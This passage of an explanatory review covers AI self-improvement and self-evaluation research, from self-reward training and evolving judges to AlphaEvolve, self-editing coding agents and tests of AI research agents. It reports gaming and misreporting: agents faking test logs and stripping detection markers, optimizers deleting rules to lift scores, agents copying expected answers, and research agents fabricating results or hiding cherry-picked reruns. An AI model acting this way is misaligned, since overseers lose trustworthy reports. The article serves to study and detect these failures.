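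Their explanation is that questions share parameters. Training adds up the changes suggested by a whole batch of questions and applies them together, so in their measurements a question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether they push in a common direction. In a batch of 256 questions, for example, suppose 156 correct labels each move the parameters one step in the same useful direction. If the other 100 labels are wrong and each moves the parameters one step in an unrelated direction, those steps largely cancel and typically add up to only about 10 steps (√100) sideways, compared with 100 if they all push the same way.

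Real updates are more complicated, since most of what a model learns from a correct label applies only to that question, but the measurements support the idea. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined update should still have improved the model's answers on 82 per cent of them. Reversing up to 30 per cent of true labels at random made the useful part of the update smaller but did not change its direction. Reversing the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, ruined its direction.

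This helps explain why voting can succeed where Zhou's judge failed. Mistakes that win a vote tend to differ from question to question, while a judge that approves of tidy wrong answers makes the same kind of error across questions. Wilson and colleagues found that rewards for confidence, which also favour one kind of answer on every question, pointed measurably away from the true-answer update. They caution that the match between voting and true answers holds for one update at a time, and that over a full run the model trained on true answers still finished ahead.

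### A final round with true answers

Qi and colleagues tested how much a model can improve when its own verdicts are the only reward. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver must work out who is which from what the characters say about one another. Every puzzle has a single solution, and adding characters makes it harder. The model judged each of its answers several times, and the researchers kept only the answers on which its verdicts mostly agreed.

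Gemma 3 4B solved 31.0 per cent of the puzzles before training, 40.7 per cent after one round of training on its own verdicts, and 44.1 per cent after three. The 44.1 per cent came from the best of four settings for how strictly to filter the verdicts. The other three settings scored between 40.4 and 42.6 per cent, below the best result after two rounds (43.3 per cent), so the third round may have added nothing. Training with true answers instead raised the score to 46.6 per cent after one round.

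The researchers also trained the model first on puzzles with two or three characters and then on puzzles with four or five, varying the judge in each round. The table gives the best result for each combination.

| Judge in the first round | Judge in the second round | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | 44.8% |
| True answers | The model | 48.0% |
| The model | True answers | 53.3% |
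| True answers | True answers | 53.3% |

When the second round of training used true answers, a first round on the model's own verdicts worked as well as a first round on true answers. When true answers came first and the model's own verdicts second, most of the advantage was missing. The harder puzzles in the second round don't fully explain this, because the model also reached about 53 per cent after a final round with true answers on the easy puzzles.

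After self-training, the model's single answers were more often right, but the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right changed little. This supports the idea of sharpening, since the model got better at choosing among solutions already within its reach and found few new ones. The result is also compatible with the findings of Wilson and colleagues, because a correct answer that is too rare to win the vote can still turn up once in 32 attempts, and practice on other questions can then make it the most common answer. The idea that self-training only sharpens answers one question at a time is too narrow, but neither study shows self-reward producing solutions that were previously out of reach.

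How close self-training came to training with true answers also depended on the model. Gemma 3 12B, trained on cases in which it had turned a rejected answer into an accepted one, scored 52.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 when trained with true answers. The 1-billion-parameter version gained nothing from the same method. On a broader set of mathematics and science questions, which included proofs, self-training changed the 4-billion-parameter model's scores on five tests by between −0.2 and 2.9 points. Qi and colleagues suspect that this model could not reliably tell a plausible but flawed argument from a sound one, though they could not rule out that the training questions suited the tests less well.

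### RecurSE: training a judge on its own verdicts

Liu and colleagues trained a model to judge answers rather than write them. In RecurSE, the judge reads an answer, explains its reasoning and decides whether the answer meets each rule in a rubric. A copy of the same model then scores that reasoning from 0 to 4 against a second rubric on how to judge well. This score is the reward, and it is calculated without using correct verdicts. After each step, the copy takes on the judge's new parameters.

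The method failed when the copy answered in the same yes-or-no format as the judge. Training that made "yes" more likely in the judge's verdicts also made it more likely in the copy's, so the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73 per cent. With scores from 0 to 4 instead, accuracy rose from 72.4 to 78.7 per cent over the same stretch of training.

The reward cannot show when to stop, so Liu and colleagues use 100 prompts on which people have verified the verdicts. Every ten steps they calculate

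V = (A + 2F) / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy and F measures how closely the copy's scores match the human-verified ones, with 1 for a perfect match. F counts twice because training depends on the difference between two scores, and either of them may be wrong. They keep the version with the highest V. For Qwen3.5-9B that came near step 130, with V at 0.742 and A at 0.737. F was therefore about 0.745, so the copy's scores were still off by about one point on average.

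| Test | Before training | Near step 130 | At the end (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, used for stopping | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All rules, similar tasks | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical answers | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing between two answers | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional work | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |

A developer who watched only accuracy on the hard rules would have trained to the end and got a worse judge on every other test. The headline gain of 12.9 points was measured on the same 100 prompts used to choose the stopping point. The gains on the three outside tests in the table are modest, between 1.6 and 3.4 points, but more trustworthy. The margin of error on V is about five or six points either way, so 100 prompts are better for finding a good range of training steps than the exact best step.

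Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge and its copy need to improve together. A frozen copy raised accuracy on the hard rules only to 62.7 per cent. But a larger, fixed outside model reached 73.1 per cent, nearly as high as a copy that improved with the judge. The outside model also did slightly better at choosing between two answers and at grading summaries, though much worse on medical answers. Updating the copy along with the judge was therefore useful but not always the best choice.

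### How much outside signal is enough

A training loop with no outside signal risks model collapse, the gradual loss of variety that Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. Researchers usually answer that a steady supply of real data prevents collapse, and Zenil's analysis supports this, but self-reward adds no real data. Filtering answers by the model's own verdicts can also speed up the loss of variety.

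Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, measured this loss exactly in a simulation with only 4,096 possible outputs. A program learned to produce sequences of four symbols while a judge learned alongside it. By the third round the program produced almost the same output every time. Its true quality had stopped improving after the first round, but the judge's scores kept rising. Final quality averaged 1.59. Updating the judge only once for every ten updates of the program raised it to 1.91, and also correcting the judge on a small labelled sample raised it to 1.98. Constant access to true quality gave 2.21. The simulation contains no language model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how many labels a real system would need.

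With real models, which answers get true labels seems to matter as well as how many do. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) describes CARE, a method that predicts which of a model's majority answers would mislead training most and gets true labels for those. It keeps the model's own labels where the model is confident. CARE did better than both test-time reinforcement learning and labelling questions at random, and came fairly close to training with true answers to every question.

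If someone can state the problem formally, a program can replace the labels. *Checking the Checkers* required the majority answer to also pass a proof check in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. It reports that the results matched those of true-answer rewards on average across nine benchmarks, for three models.

Nobody has established a general minimum for how much external checking is needed, and the amounts in these experiments are hard to compare. The proof checker tests every answer that earns a reward, while RecurSE's 100 prompts affect only the decision about when to stop training. The amount needed also depends on the kind of error. A few labels may be enough when mistakes are scattered, but a mistake that the model makes on every question will remain unless some of the labels expose it. Even a perfect signal has limits. In Zhou's experiment, rewarding only correct answers stopped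 the false approval but raised accuracy by just three points.

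## Self-modifying programs scored by tests

The rules of the board game Go determine who won each finished game, so a program learning Go gets a correct result each time it plays, without labels from people or scores from a model.

### Beating earlier versions

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. From time to time, the newest version played 400 games against the best version and took its place if it won more than 55 per cent. Two equally strong players would each win about 200 games, give or take 10, so a change that made no difference to playing strength would pass about one time in 50. After three days of training, the program won all 100 games against the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

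Each of those verdicts was correct but concerned only one opponent. Ratings built from such games usually give each player a single number for strength, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the numbers imply that A will usually beat C.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, showed how badly this can fail. They trained an adversary program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had also learned through self-play. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would reply to its moves. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to most amateurs.

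Suppose KataGo beats a certain amateur in 999 of 1,000 games. Since the adversary beats KataGo in 97 per cent of games, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the adversary would beat the amateur in 99.997 per cent, but the amateur would probably win.

The adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, because KataGo does not detect the threat in time to save it. An earlier adversary exploited the computer scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too soon. That attack worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little, and a ban on early passing stopped it. The ring attack still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several leading programs without a computer's help.

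In self-play, KataGo faced only opponents that had learned the game in the same way. If none of them built this trap, KataGo never lost a game by misjudging a ring, so it had no such losses to learn from. A rising win rate against earlier versions could not reveal a weakness that all the versions shared. The ratings still reflected its strength in ordinary play, since KataGo does beat professionals.

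*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three repairs. KataGo's developer had already set a small share of its practice games to start from positions that contained the trap. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But after further training, which took 8 per cent as much computing power as the defence, the adversary won 92 per cent of games. A stronger network from May 2024 still lost 56 per cent of games to another ring-building adversary, even with a very deep search.

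The second repair alternated between training an adversary and training a defender for nine rounds. Each defender usually beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds when given a modest amount of search, so results against past adversaries would have looked like steady progress. The researchers then trained a new adversary outside those rounds, using less than 5 per cent of the final defender's computing power. It won 81 per cent of games at a moderate search depth. It was less effective when the defender searched more deeply, so the nine rounds had provided some protection.

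The third repair, a different type of neural network, also left the program open to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because playing only similar opponents does little to push a program to explore unusual positions. The newest network they attacked is more than two years old, so current versions may be more resistant.

### Exact scores for new programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, applies automatic scoring to mathematics and engineering. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results. Gemini language models propose changes to the code, and the scorer runs each new version. The system then uses high-scoring versions as examples for the next proposals, regardless of the models' own opinion of the changes.

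Outsiders can check some of the results completely. One old problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record. A reader can check it using only the published coordinates and a short program that confirms each of the 175,528 pairs of spheres is far enough apart. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method from 1969 needs 49. Anyone can verify this by working through the algebra.

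These checks prove that a construction works, but not that it is new or the best possible. The scorer also has to be exact. If it rounded distances, it might accept spheres that overlap slightly, and a search that tries thousands of candidates would probably find such an error.

The gains inside Google are harder to confirm because outsiders cannot repeat the measurements in its data centres and have to rely on the company's own. Google reported that a new scheduling rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources, and that faster code cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. The faster training is a small case of self-improvement, since Gemini models helped bring it about. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites AlphaEvolve as an example of a system that improves the infrastructure used to develop AI.

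### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's machine but replaces proof with testing. It begins with one coding agent. In each round, the system picks a version of the agent, which examines past failures and edits its own code, such as its tools and its procedure for solving a task. The underlying language model stays the same. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and, if the new version can still edit code, adds it to an archive. Versions with high scores are more likely to be picked, but weaker versions stay in the archive because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better agent later.

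Its developers reported that its score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some of the SWE-bench gain is due to selection, because the same benchmark was used to guide development. If the system had scored all 80 versions on 200 tasks each, with independent errors, luck would account for roughly 7 to 9 of the 30 points. The improved agent also did better when the developers swapped in other language models, which suggests that many of its changes were useful beyond the original set-up.

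The developers also described a clear case of gaming. Some agents claimed to have run tests they had never run and wrote fake logs to match. To detect this, the developers created a score based on special markers that the software added when an agent really used a tool. They then had the system try to improve that score. One version reached a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detection no longer worked. The developers could trace what had happened because they had kept a record of every change.

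### Replacing the judge during a run

A fixed benchmark stops being useful once most versions pass it. One answer is to revise the judge as the agent improves. The system in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) runs the current agent on a set of tasks, revises the rubric to target the weaknesses this exposes, and then changes the agent's harness to address them. But as *DecoEvo* warns, a loop that selects rubric changes by the current system's score can appear to make progress just by making the rubric easier to satisfy.

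*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets judges change only under strict conditions. Each version in the system contains agents that do the work, agents that judge it, and an agent that edits the code of both. The system freezes one judge for each kind of work and uses it to score every version until the next checkpoint. Meanwhile, it develops rival judges and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with human or objective labels. The labels are real decisions to accept or reject papers for paper reviewing, and marks that people gave to proofs for mathematics.

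At a checkpoint, a rival replaces the current judge only if it scores higher on the anchor. The score is a cautious estimate that penalises small samples, so a rival cannot replace the judge just by being lucky on a few examples. A judge that is right on 9 of 10 examples scores about 64 per cent, while one that is right on 85 of 100 scores about 78 per cent.

After replacing a judge, the system erases every score that depended on the old one, because scores from different judges are not comparable. It keeps the outputs so that the new judge can rescore them if the search returns to those versions. In a control run that kept the old scores, the new judge hardly changed the ranking. Checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on, which keeps the amount of rescoring proportional to the length of the search.

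The largest reported gains are in writing scientific papers. Four automated reviewers each judged 100 papers from three writing agents. One agent came from a search with a fixed judge, and the other two from the Red Queen system.

| Reviewer | Fixed-judge writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Red Queen writer, about five times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| HyperAgents | 12% | 43% | 40% |
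| From the fixed-judge search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| From the Red Queen search | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

The headline comparison, 21.8 against 40.5 per cent, involves very different amounts of searching, but most of the gain remains when the amounts are similar and the Red Queen system's own reviewer is excluded. The other three reviewers accepted an average of 25.7 per cent of the fixed-judge writer's papers and 42.0 per cent of those from the Red Queen writer that did a similar amount of searching.

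However, no human expert read the papers, and the automated reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 5 and 86 per cent of the most expensive writer's papers. The results therefore show only that the new writers were better at satisfying automated reviewers, including some that had not guided their development. It is unknown whether the papers contained better science.

The reviewer from the fixed-judge search also accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, the Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted, and it rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. Half of a reviewer's score came from recognising good human papers, a quarter from recognising bad ones, and a quarter from rejecting the collected AI papers. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and about 30 per cent of AI-written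 ones.

This made the reviewer strict with all the papers. People had accepted half of the 100 human papers, and the reviewer agreed with 80 per cent of their decisions. These figures imply that it accepted about 31 of the 50 papers people had accepted and one of the 50 they had rejected. Equal acceptance rates show fair treatment only if the AI papers were as good as the human ones, which nobody had established.

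The proof results are weaker. Three automated graders marked solutions to 20 Olympiad problems, giving each solution a score out of seven. At a similar search cost, the Red Queen prover and the fixed-judge prover both averaged 3.73. After a longer search, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover. Without the Red Queen system's own grader, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed prover 4.08. The hand-designed prover also earned full marks more often, in 55.0 per cent of gradings compared with 48.3 per cent for the Red Queen prover. All these differences are within the margin of error. In a blog post about the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues call the wins narrow.

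For programming, which already had ordinary tests, the researchers added an evolving code reviewer as a second source of feedback. The resulting agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE, compared with 75.0 per cent for the agent from the fixed-judge search. Tests decided these scores, so the reviewer could not inflate them. But the difference is only two tasks out of 28.

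### What the fixed labels cannot measure

Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which relies on a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which has no such evaluator and can change the criteria for improvement. The Red Queen system falls between the two. Like RecurSE, it improves its judge during the run, but every promotion depends at least partly on human or objective labels.

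Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the labels limit what the judge can learn. Successive judges can drift in the wrong direction if the labels are noisy or biased, and even with accurate labels they can learn only the distinctions the labels contain. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 labelled examples, and a replacement must do better on the same set. Each new judge has to get at least one more example right, so there can be at most 20 replacements. Once a judge gets all 100 right, no other judge can replace it, even one that is better in some way the examples don't cover.

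The researchers suggest adding other goals while keeping the labels as a safeguard against drift. Their reviewer for AI-written papers is a first attempt at this, since the original labels covered only human work. But each added goal needs its own justification. For example, the labels could not establish how many of the AI-written papers deserved rejection.

### Wrong labels and faulty scoring

An anchor can also be wrong, and a loop will then move the system towards the error. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that rewrote the instructions of agents reviewing contracts. Human reviewers had marked which clauses broke the rules, and software converted their comments into labels. When a particular piece of text was missing from a record, the software labelled the clause acceptable, even if the reviewer had written that it was not.

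One contract lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the contract was wrongly labeled as having no violation, so the judge counted the report as a false alarm. To remove this apparent mistake, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This raised the agent's score but made the agent worse at its job, because it needed those rules for every similar contract. In a one-off evaluation, with no optimizer acting on the score, the bad label would have produced only one wrong mark.

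In the second case, where the labels were not at fault, an optimizer was trying to make a model judge's ratings of computer code match reference ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric to apply, the judge returned prose instead of ratings, and the software that read its output filled in a 3 for every quality being rated. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the broken instructions.

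Rating every program 3 can score better than actually judging them, because 3 is near the middle of the ratings. If the correct ratings for four programs are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives 4, 4, 3 and 5, its average error is 1. Giving every program a 3 has an average error of only 0.5, although it doesn't show which program is better. A person discovered the fault by inspecting the winning instructions. A rule that rejected any output without ratings would have caught it automatically.

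The same work describes a simple way to detect leaked answers. One contract test wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. Agents that scored 100 per cent on all 47 cases had therefore passed this one too, by copying the expected answers from saved files. Without those files or access to tools, the score was 68.1 per cent. The system now deliberately includes impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. An agent could still avoid detection by failing the impossible cases on purpose.

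These reports come from one company and use small test sets, and most tests were run only once. Outsiders cannot rerun the systems. The reports show that such failures happen but not how often.

### An anchor of ten examples

Fixed labels are expensive, so it matters how many a loop needs. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used only ten reference items to guide an evolving metric. The metric combines small detectors, each for one kind of flaw. The system changes the combination to agree better with the ten items, and also takes account of consensus on unlabelled outputs. A second labelled set, which the system never reads, serves as an audit.

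Ten items alone would be a weak test, because a metric that is right 80 per cent of the time has an 11 per cent chance of matching all ten. Among 100 such metrics, about 11 would get perfect scores on average. The separate audit can expose these lucky matches.

The researchers let the evolved metric guide a loop that improved agents' skills in programming, database queries and report writing. The loop achieved between 88 and 110 per cent of the held-out gain it achieved when guided by true answers or the best available rubric. The comparison is most convincing for code and queries, where correctness is easier to establish. The reports had no reference answers, so a gain measured by a rubric could reflect the rubric's faults.

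When the researchers removed the safeguards tied to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a detector that carried no useful information. Even with the safeguards, agents in the report-writing task learned to exploit the rubric, which an independent judge exposed. After Zhang and colleagues added a detector for this exploit, another judge preferred the new reports to the originals in 77 per cent of the pairs in which it reached a decision.

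## AI research agents whose claims were checked from outside

A research agent plans experiments, runs them, interprets the results and writes a paper about them. In the paper, the agent judges its own work by stating what the experiments found and how much the findings matter. A company that let agents develop its next model would depend on these judgments. In 2026, several groups compared them with checks the agents did not control.

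### Shadow evaluations

Peer review is the usual outside check on a paper, but one acceptance is weak evidence about the system that wrote it. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a group of agents produce a machine-learning paper. Three failed, and a venue for AI-written research accepted the fourth. Someone who saw only the accepted paper would not know about the failures. Reviewers also disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same submissions, and the results implied that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers.

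*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes those conference results and proposes a stricter check called a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

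The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other, called TabPFN after the model it studied, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The task was to design a detector that warns when new data differs from what such a model was built for.

For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days in a general-purpose harness called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 of credits for its own use, a separate budget for experiments, and web access. The authors then scored its papers as they would conference submissions.

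| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature thoroughly enough to impress the authors. Their first hypotheses also resembled the authors' early ideas.

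The agents then gave up on those ideas too soon. The personas agent had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on the first method after five hours. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. Although it had more than 100 hours left, it never returned to the search and instead wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not work. One of the original authors called this a "proof by example", since the failure of a few signals does not show that every signal would fail.

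### Finding a fault and repairing it

The agents received repeated warnings from a second copy of the model, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. It assessed each draft and never recommended acceptance. Its final reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts made independently.

| Paper | Human expert's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
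| Personas | The main traits seem hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measure is weak and may be circular | A fixed word list may measure topic instead of verbosity |
| Personas | Heavy hedging obscures what the agent did | A 40-line passage argues with imaginary reviewers |
| TabPFN | The conclusion generalises too far from a few experiments | Six failed statistics do not show that there is no advantage |
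| TabPFN | There is no original positive result | The paper largely confirms what people already believed |

Detecting a fault during review is different from responding to it by changing the research. In the TabPFN review, the agent correctly objected that six failures prove little. A good response would have been to test stronger detectors or start again with another approach, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. These changes can make a false claim true, but they do not answer the research question.

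Suppose a draft has ten serious faults, a reviewer finds eight, and the agent repairs one in every eight reported to it, so nine remain. A perfect reviewer would find all ten, but the agent would still repair only one or two. In this example, better detection hardly helps until the agent repairs a larger share of the faults the reviewer finds.

The form of the reviews may have contributed to the problem. They listed the decisive faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The reviews were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. One of three outside AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports even though the other two were much more critical.

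Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reviews like these could help train better research agents, because the reviewer seems to judge papers better than the agent writes them. But they point out that both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts, so a proper test would include papers that deserve acceptance.

In a repeat of the TabPFN experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own harness, made many of the same mistakes. It did find a real dataset for its tests, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had too little left to test the best one convincingly.

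Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. More time would probably not have helped, since both Opus runs ended with over half the model credits unspent. In a separate essay, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two members of the team acknowledge that they are known for a position on recursive self-improvement, which could influence their research. They want future teams to include people who disagree with them.

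### Recreating an unseen training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a related test that Epoch AI ran with a numerical score. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a way of training language models. It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

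On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the improvement that SDPO had brought, but it slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported progress. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. In its working notes, Fable 5 wrote that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both also overstated how original their methods were.

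The records show that both models had detected that the repeats would inflate their scores. Here too, the models detected a fault but did not fix it, and this time the fault was in the evidence itself. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. Whichever it was, a person would have to examine the training runs before using the result.

No model matched the original score, even when Epoch supplied the text of the SDPO paper, which suggests that carrying out a known idea was difficult in itself. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but it did not mention SDPO in its account. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but gave up after several poor results. The test covers only one invention, however, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

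### Nine agents and 15 open problems

*Into the Unknown*, a Carnegie Mellon University study (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), tested more agents on a wider range of science. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers. One task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method could tolerate before it gave a wrong result. Nine agents each worked on every problem with no time limit, producing 135 papers in total.

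Nobody knew the right answers, so the scientists specified what a successful paper would have to contain. Claude Opus 5 turned their criteria into a first draft of the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. The rubrics cover three conditions:

- integrity, which requires, for instance, that the numbers in the paper match the experiment logs;
- completeness, which requires all the promised material;
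- sufficiency, which requires the paper to meet the scientist's standard for success.

The agents saw all these conditions before they started. None of the 135 papers met all three, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common reasons were claims about work that the agent had not done and differences between the paper and its code or records. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reanalyses the verdicts and shows how widely the agents differed.

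| Agent | Papers that passed on integrity, out of 15 | Failed checks of whether paper and code match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 28% |
| Each of the other six | 0 | 56–84% |

The standard was strict because each paper had to pass every one of its integrity checks, about 18 on average. A paper with an independent 95 per cent chance of passing each of 18 checks would pass them all only 40 per cent of the time. But *Beyond fabrication* counts 469 failed checks, roughly four for each paper that failed, so the failures were mostly more than isolated slips.

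The agents could also correct their work. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it and had it assess whether its submission was complete, for up to five rounds. Inc. Russia, a business publication, reported that only one paper in the test was fully complete. Lee and colleagues list lenient self-checking among the agents' recurring weaknesses.

The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and came first, so self-preference could have affected the ranking. Self-preference can't easily explain the main result, because even Astra's own papers all failed. Astra graded every paper four times. All four verdicts on an individual check agreed 90 per cent of the time, and the integrity verdict changed between repeats for only 11 papers.

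That consistency shows that the verdicts were repeatable, but checking their accuracy required people. Inc. Russia reports that scientists agreed with Astra on the direction of the research in every case and on its scientific quality in about two thirds of cases. The verdicts on integrity deserve more confidence than those on quality, because many integrity verdicts only require comparing a claim with a log.

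Longer runs tended to score lower on integrity. The median run time was 2.3 hours for papers that passed and 9.2 hours for papers that failed. A longer run may give an agent more chances to lose track of what it has done, but the difference could also come from which agents were slower. Astra scored highest on integrity and was one of the quickest, with a median of 1.3 hours according to Inc. Russia, while the slower DeepSeek V4 Pro never passed.

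Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable misreporting in their two main papers. They found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent, which had been instructed to double-check such work, caught all five. Two projects are too few to establish that double-checking kept misreporting out of the papers, but they do show that an agent can report a failure honestly.

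*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) objects that almost all tests of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. This objection applies to the shadow evaluations and is serious, because the paper cites leaderboards on which Opus 4.8 scored 10 per cent and Astra scored 65 per cent. The Carnegie Mellon test partly answers it, because Astra's papers were far more honest than those of Opus 4.8 but still did not meet the scientists' conditions.

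### Success with a fixed measure

Agents have done much better when someone else has defined success and can measure it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave a team of nine agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model has to learn a task from a weaker model's unreliable labels, and the aim is to make it perform as well as if it had learned from correct ones. Anthropic measured success as

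gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60 and correct labels would bring the student to 80, a student that scores 70 has recovered half the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on held-out tasks, a score of about 65 in this example. The agents recovered 0.97, a score of about 79, within five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000. These are the company's own figures, and the two efforts were not equal because the people were tuning earlier methods, but a difference this large on held-out tasks is hard to attribute to luck.

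Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test with a strict outside check. Eighteen models tried to train a small language model, with 124 million parameters, to a prediction error, or loss, of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. They had no internet access, and some runs lasted more than a week.

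Every result depends partly on luck, because training starts from random numbers. To claim a record, an agent therefore had to train the same recipe eight times from starting points it could not change. A program the agent could not edit accepted the claim only if the average loss was below 3.27859. A recipe that only just reached 3.28 would pass by chance about once in 1,000 claims. An agent that made 50 independent claims of this kind would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false record, so even this check works best when agents make few claims.

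Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps. It closed 82 per cent of the gap between the starting recipe and the human claim, removing 564 of the 690 steps. Opus 5 closed 54 per cent of the gap and GPT-5.6 Sol 36 per cent. No agent beat the human claim, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs.

The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected an idea after a single run, or mistook a bug in their own code for proof that the idea was bad. Stronger models repeated borderline experiments and returned to rejected ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 found that some pairs of changes helped when combined, although each did harm alone. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much results vary by chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and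 those runs were concentrated among the best.

In Epoch's test, the same Fable 5 had repeated runs to find lucky results. Prime Intellect's rules made that tactic nearly useless. The company had designed the rules after agents in earlier experiments abused the number of repeats to pass its statistical test. An automatic monitor then found no cheating in hundreds of hourly reports. The tasks and harnesses differed between the two tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

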